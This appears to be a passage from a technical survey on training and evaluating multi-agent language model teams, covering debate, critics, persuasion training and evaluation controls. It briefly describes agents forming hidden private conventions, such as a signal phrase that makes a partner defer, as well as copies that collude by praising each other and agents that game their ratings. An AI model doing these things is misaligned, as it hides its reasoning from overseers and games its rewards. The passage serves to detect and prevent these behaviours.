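Shared errors lower the maximum accuracy a team can reach by choosing between its agents' answers. If two agents each solve 70% of problems, that maximum is 91% when their errors are independent (1 − 0.3²) and 70% when they fail on exactly the same problems. To test whether shared errors are why a team failed to gain, an evaluator can replace one agent with an equally accurate model whose errors overlap less with the other agent's. If the team then gains, shared errors were limiting it.

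### Reasoning that already contains a debate

Reasoning models write at length before answering, and they often object to their own ideas. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is an internal debate between perspectives and helps make the models accurate. If so, a second agent might have little to add.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the written reasoning of several models on 8,262 problems. The share of texts containing questions followed by answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training, and the share containing shifts in perspective was 21 points higher. This comparison is correlational, and it depends on a judge that divides one model's text into several speakers, with no true number of speakers to check against. On transcripts of real debates with the names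 removed, the judge assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

To test causation, the researchers found a pattern of activity in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model questioned and checked its work more. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns helped much less.

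Strengthening the pattern improved accuracy, but it isn't clear that debate was the reason. Strengthening it may just have prompted the model to check its work more often. Critics of this method have found that many supposed reasoning patterns respond mainly to particular words, and that strengthening them barely changes test scores or slightly lowers them, though other researchers have reported gains. Suppressing the pattern made all four conversational behaviours rarer, but accuracy fell only to 23.8%. It should have fallen further if internal debate had been producing most of the model's right answers.

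A training experiment gives better evidence that the conversational form itself matters. Kim, Lai and colleagues first trained small models on worked examples written either as dialogue or as monologue, then rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. After 40 steps of reward training, a Qwen model first trained on dialogue solved 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for one first trained on monologue. The two later reached almost the same accuracy, so dialogue mainly made this model learn faster.

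None of these experiments measured whether a model that debates internally gains less from a partner. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer. It tested five copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on difficult multiple-choice questions. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.91 before any discussion, so the five agents were equivalent to about 1.08 independent voters (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.91)). After debate, the correlation was 0.98. But copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without this kind of reasoning, started at about 0.96. Shared errors therefore explain the lack of room for improvement at least as well as internal debate does. A causal test would vary the amount of reasoning in one model, both alone and in a team.

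### Diagnosing one failing pair

Suppose two agents must decide whether each of 100 orders can go out on Friday. One has the customers' emails and the other has the stock list. The pair gets 58 orders right, and its developer makes the following runs.

| Run | Orders right |
|---|---|
| One agent, all facts in one message | 94 |
| One agent, all facts spread over 12 messages | 92 |
| Pair, ordinary dialogue | 58 |
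| Pair, software asks every question | 61 |
| Pair, software answers every question | 91 |

One agent with all the facts gets 94 of 100 orders right, so the agents can do the task. Spreading the facts over 12 messages lowers the score by only two points, so they can also follow a conversation. Errors that an agent makes even with all the facts can account for at most about 6 of the pair's 42 failures. With reasoning turned down, the solo agent gets 85 right and the pair gets 50. The gap is then 35 points instead of 36, so internal reasoning doesn't explain why the dialogue fails to help.

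To check whether the agents are deferring to each other, the developer has both record their current answer privately after every turn. An agent entered the right answer and later dropped it in only 3 of the 42 failures. Even if deference caused all three, it would not account for most of the loss.

Scripted answers recover 33 of the 36 missing points, while scripted questions recover 3, a gain that could be chance with only 100 orders. The agents therefore ask good questions and use the answers well, but they don't answer each other. The developer next asks each agent the same questions outside the dialogue. Each answers 98% correctly, so the agents can find the facts. Reminding them to answer questions raises the pair's score only to 60, but a prompt that credits an agent with a tenth of an order for each correct answer it gives its partner raises the score to 88.

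The team fails to gain because the agents don't help, even though they understand the task. If the reminder had worked as well as the credit, the more likely explanation would have been that the agents were overlooking their partner's questions.

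## Improving collaboration and testing the improvement

In the Friday orders example, one change to the prompt raised the pair's score from 58 to 88. Changes like this take little effort, so they are worth trying before training a model.

### Changes that need no training

Instructions work best when they target the step that fails. Sun and colleagues recovered over a third of the collaboration gap by adding four stage-by-stage clauses to the prompt. General advice to stand firm is less useful because agents that keep more of their right answers also keep more of their wrong ones, as Hussain and Nielbo found.

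Changing who speaks first can also help, but the best order depends on the procedure. In the mazes, pairs usually did better when the stronger model went first, and relay inference uses this. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found the opposite on trivia questions. They paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and had both answer privately before they talked. The pair scored 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first. The agent that answered first also read its partner's answer first, so it was the first to face pressure to change its own.

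Agents can also talk less often. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) compares selective debate with full debate, in which three agents answer twice, for six responses per question. If one agent answers first and only 30% of questions go on to the full debate, the average falls to 2.5 responses (1 + 0.3 × 5). Choosing which questions to debate is difficult. An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide, as Bertalanič and Fortuna's overconfident Qwen agents showed. Another option is to let two agents answer and start a discussion only if they disagree. This misses errors they share, but discussion seldom corrects those.

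### Learning from conversations with oneself

Coral's training method needs no human conversations. One model plays both agents, and software samples several replies at the same point in a conversation. Ni and colleagues then use the turns that convinced the partner of the right solution as preferred examples. Preference training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

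In the coat conversation, B objected that the 20% rise and the 20% cut cancel out. Suppose the model, playing A, produces two replies. One asks what 20% of the raised price is, and B then works out $48. The other agrees that the coat costs $50. The first reply becomes the preferred example and the second becomes the rejected one, although neither contains the right answer.

Ni and colleagues report that this training produced gains of up to 16.7 percentage points over fine-tuning the same base model to reason step by step on its own. They tested Llama-3.1, Ministral and Qwen-2.5 models. Human evaluators also found that the trained models disagreed more effectively and conversed more naturally.

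The April 2025 version reported a gain of up to 29.4% over a different baseline, an equivalent single agent reasoning step by step, apparently without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can improve a model's solo answers, so the larger figure may include gains that solo training would also have produced. The difference between the two figures does not isolate that effect, because the two versions used different sets of tasks and each figure is a best result, not an average.

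### Learning when to hold firm and when to give way

Coral's preferred examples come from agents that persuade. A good teammate must also judge when to be persuaded, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to do both. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discussed trivia questions. They argued from logic, emotion or credibility when persuading, and were told to be either receptive or resistant when listening. Every combination produced a different reply, so the possible conversations about each question formed a tree up to four turns deep.

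The researchers scored each turn by its own answer and by everything that followed from it:

score of a turn = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0 + the scores of all direct replies to it

A turn scores 3 if the agent keeps the right answer and gets two right replies before the conversation ends. A turn scores 0 if the agent gives in and gets two wrong replies. The researchers compared turns that responded to the same message and kept pairs whose answers differed. Examples of justified resistance were more common, so they dropped some to balance the two kinds.

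They then tested Llama-3.1-70B on new dialogues of the same kind. In half of them the model had a right answer and should have kept it, and in the other half it had a wrong answer and should have adopted its partner's. The table shows the percentage of dialogues in which it ended with the right answer.

| Training | Should hold firm | Should give way | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
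| Only to accept | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Only to resist | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance, which none of the immediate-answer prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tried could do. Training only to resist didn't improve resistance on average. Its results varied widely between runs, and in another test some models trained this way had stopped answering questions altogether. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, training only to resist did raise resistance, from 27.1% to 54.7%, but it cut acceptance from 59.2% to 19.4%.

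The gain for teams was smaller. When the trained 70B model worked with an untrained 8B model on trivia, the average score over both speaking orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%. When the 70B model went first, the discussion still lowered its score by 2.1 points, so the team did worse than the 70B model alone.

On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning, the untrained pair scored 78.5% when the weaker model went first and 73.2% when the stronger one did. With the trained model, the scores were 77.7% and 78.5%. The order mattered little after training, but the best score was no higher than the untrained pair's. Training is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which model will be stronger on a given question.

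Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at what makes a trained model switch to its partner's answer. In the 8B version, they could predict about 96% of decisions from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and its partner's. Whether the partner was right did not significantly improve the prediction. The training seems to teach a model to choose the answer it rates as more plausible. This works when that answer is right, but fails on the model's strongest misconceptions.

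### Rewarding an agent for what its partners do next

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, trained agents while they talked to each other. In their method, MAPoRL, another network called a verifier estimates the probability that an answer is right. An agent's reward for a message depends on its own answer and on the answers that all the agents give later:

reward = (own score now + γ × team's average next turn + γ² × team's average the turn after) / (1 + γ + γ²)

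The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. In the paper's illustration, one agent's first answer scores 0.18, and the three agents average 0.58 on the next turn and 0.94 on the one after. If γ is 1, that agent receives (0.18 + 0.58 + 0.94) / 3, or 0.57, although its first answer was probably wrong. An agent whose first answer scored 0.99 receives 0.84. Either agent may get credit for progress it didn't contribute to, but over many conversations, messages that help should receive more.

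Park and colleagues use a simplified game to explain why the agents should learn together. Suppose exploring an uncertain idea gives an agent a lower immediate reward (C) than answering in the usual way (I), but leads to a high reward (S) if the partner explores too. If the partner explores with probability π, exploring pays when

(S − I) × π ≥ I − C

With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for S, I and C, exploring is worthwhile for an agent only if its partner explores at least half the time. An agent that trains with a fixed partner that explores less than this will learn not to explore. If both agents are learning, each can come to explore often enough to make exploring worthwhile for the other.

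The researchers trained Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, in pairs and tested it in teams of three. On school mathematics, untrained agents changed 10.2% of all answers from wrong to right in the second turn and 9.1% from right to wrong. Trained agents changed 14.3% from wrong to right and 2.3% from right to wrong. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, corrections rose from 7.6% to 12.7%, but changes from right to wrong also rose, from 7.2% to 8.6%. Extra rewards for following a correct majority or persuading others added little.

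The improvement does not seem to come from knowing more mathematics, because without conversation the untrained model solved 60.9% of the problems and the trained versions solved 60.4% and 61.1%. But the trained models might have learned to revise a draft better, regardless of who wrote the other messages, and only a reflection control with the trained model could rule that out. The skill carried over between subjects. Agents trained on the statements improved from 67.7% to 72.0% on mathematics over three turns, while untrained agents fell to 64.0%.

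Imitation worked much worse. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,280 of the best conversations from untrained agents, all of which had ended in the right answer, accuracy fell by about 11 points in both the second and third turns. A successful conversation contains many messages that did not help it succeed, and a model trained by imitation learns to produce those too.

### Training a critic

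In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) divided the work between an actor, which answers, and a critic, which comments on its answers. An ordinary conversation may contain few useful comments to learn from, so the researchers produced some deliberately. At each round, the model wrote one response normally, one with a hint towards the right answer and one with a hint towards a wrong answer. The researchers then simulated another round several times from each response and recorded how often the actor ended up right.

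Suppose the actor gets the question right 40% of the time after an ordinary comment and 70% after a hinted one. If that difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the hinted comment becomes the preferred example. The critic learns first, and the actor then learns to work with it.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after five rounds, in percent. The solo-trained models learned to give single answers and then took part in the same kind of discussion.

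| Test | Untrained team | Solo-trained models | Only actor trained | Only critic trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 88.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 63.5 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 51.4 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 92.3 | 92.5 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| ARC (reasoning) | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 86.6 | 88.1 |

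On BoolQ, training only the actor produced 5.6 of the 7.6 points gained. Trained actors also scored higher on that test in the first round, before they had read any criticism, so part of the improvement came from answering better on their own. Untrained critics tended to agree with wrong answers, while trained ones objected and gave details. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, however, accuracy on MMLU fell from 57.8% to 51.0% after training. Estornell and colleagues trained and tested each team on the same kind of question, so they could not say how well the method would work on other kinds.

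Hints require an answer key, which tasks such as creative writing don't have. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) presents CoNL, a method for such tasks. Four copies of one model each propose a solution, rank one another's proposals and write critiques, then revise their solutions and rank them again. For each solution it criticised, a critic earns a reward equal to the rise in that solution's rating, or nothing if the rating falls. In one example, an agent pointed out a counting error, and the corrected solution's rating rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic earned 0.28. Another agent attacked a correct proof with bad reasoning. The proof's rating fell from 0.82 to 0.80, so the critic earned nothing.

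The ratings are relative, so a solution can rise without improving if the others get worse. Every agent that criticised it also shares the credit. Copies could also learn to praise each other, so Sui and Hooi gave them different personas to discourage this. They also didn't reward the first ranking, because an agent could otherwise rate a solution low at first to make its later rise look larger.

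The researchers tested CoNL on problems with known answers. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was 87.1% with the full method and 83.5% without the reward for critiques. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the figures were 73.5% and 68.2%, a difference of fewer than two of the 30 problems. The critiques led agents to correct 41.2% of wrong AIME solutions and spoil 9.4% of right ones. If 60 of 100 solutions started out right, agents would correct about 16 and spoil about 6. The model had trained on problems from the same benchmarks, though without their answers, so the results don't show how well it would critique solutions to unfamiliar problems.

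### Telling a good suggestion from a bad one

In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained agents to evaluate suggestions, using the card puzzle among other tasks. The cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the agent plans to turn only U. Its partner suggests turning 8 as well. A good teammate would reject this, because nothing behind the 8 could break the rule, but the suggestion might prompt it to rethink its plan and realize that the 9 needs turning.

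During training, software computes how likely the agent's reply is under the ordinary prompt and under the same prompt with an added note that the partner's suggestion will definitely not improve the agent's performance. The agent earns a reward for doing the task well and receives a penalty if the note greatly changes the likelihood of its reply. Both prompts include the suggestion, so the note should have little effect on an agent that adopts the suggestion after checking its logic, but should deter one that adopts it merely because a partner made it.

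In an experiment without free dialogue, a penalty weight of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01 the agents did not learn to resist bad suggestions, and at 1.0 they put consistency ahead of solving the puzzle.

On the card puzzle, groups trained this way scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.82 for the best alternative. In a task where agents work out the weights of blocks, they scored 14.1, compared with 9.6 for the best alternative, on a measure that combines how many facts the group agreed on with how many were correct. But GPT-4o made all the suggestions in both the conversations used as training data and the tests, and the other group members had received the same training. The agents may have learned to judge GPT-4o's suggestions in particular.

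### Separating teamwork from solo skill

Suppose a developer trains a model to collaborate, and the score of two copies working together on 500 problems rises from 62% to 70%. To find out how much of the rise comes from teamwork, the developer trains another copy of the original model on the same problems for just as long, but rewards it only for its own answers. The developer then tests each version in a pair and in the reflection control.

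| Version | Reflection control | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 62 |
| Trained to work alone | 66 | 68 |
| Trained to collaborate | 66 | 70 |

Six of the 8 points come from better solo skill. Training for collaboration raised the agent's solo score from 60 to 66, and a pair of solo-trained agents reaches 68 without collaboration training. Only the remaining 2 points are evidence of better teamwork, and 500 problems are too few to be sure of them. If the collaborative pair solves 30 problems that the solo-trained pair misses, and the solo-trained pair solves 20 that the collaborative pair misses, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. With the same pattern, the difference would reach two standard errors at about 1,000 problems.

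*Compositional RL* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind, using eight datasets and three ways of combining models. Rewarding the team's result raised debate scores by an average of 4.0 points over the untrained model, but only 1.1 points over the best alternative method. Solo training often helps teams as well. Its two versions improved the team's score in 19 and 21 of the 24 combinations. But in some of the rest, it made the model a worse collaborator, which a developer would have missed by testing only solo skill.

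The developer should also count how often agents adopt each other's answers. Suppose the two agents always end up agreeing, so that the pair's 500 answers count as 1,000 individual ones, and 40 more of these are right than in the reflection control. The gain could come from 80 beneficial adoptions and 40 harmful ones, or from 140 and 100. The score is the same, but in the second case the agents adopt each other's answers twice as often and would be more likely to be misled by a partner that is often wrong.

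### New partners, new tasks and private conventions

Agents that train together can come to depend on each other's habits. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) shows an extreme case in a simple cooking game, where the team earns points for putting an onion in a pot and each agent incurs a penalty for its own movements. In all 30 training runs with an ordinary method, one agent learned to avoid moving and let its partner do the work. Each pair did well together, but when two of the idle agents were paired, neither fetched the onion.

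Their remedy gives each agent an imaginary opponent during training. The opponent takes the partner's place and tries to make the agent do badly, but is penalised for straying far from the real partner's behaviour. An agent that relies on its partner for everything loses points as soon as the opponent stops working, so it learns to contribute.

Qu and colleagues also applied this method to small Qwen models debating school mathematics, and then paired models of different sizes. In the pair with the largest gain, both agents ended with the right answer on 84.8% of problems, compared with 71.0% after ordinary joint training. The other five pairs gained 1.7 to 4.3 points. With an untrained Llama model as partner, the Qwen agents' accuracy was 1.7 to 8.5 points higher than after ordinary training. When only one agent began with the right answer, debates also ended more often with both right and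 less often with both wrong.

Testing on new tasks is a separate check, and some evaluations do it only in part. *CollabBench* (2026) trains an agent with varied simulated partners in two games. It keeps 10 of the 50 household scenarios for testing but trains on all five cooking scenarios, so a higher cooking score could come from practice on those kitchens. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) has a stricter test, using seven collaboration tasks the agents have not seen. In training, it rewards agents for individual statements and requests as well as for correct choices and calculations. Three small models trained this way scored about 3 points higher per task (21 to 25 points summed over the seven) than when the same training rewarded only the team's result.

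Private conventions are harder to spot because the messages can look normal. Suppose that during training, an agent starts writing "I maintain" only when it has checked its answer by a second method, and its copy learns to defer whenever it sees that phrase. The pair will improve, and each agent will seem to be responding to a good argument. But an unfamiliar agent that writes "I maintain" out of habit will win every disagreement with either of them.

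To look for such conventions, the developer in the example can repeat the collaboration training from a different random start and pair one agent from each run. If these mixed pairs score 68 instead of 70, the last 2 points probably depended on habits specific to each original pair. The developer can also have another model reword every message without changing its meaning. A pair that argues from the content should score about the same, while the agents that rely on "I maintain" will lose their signal.
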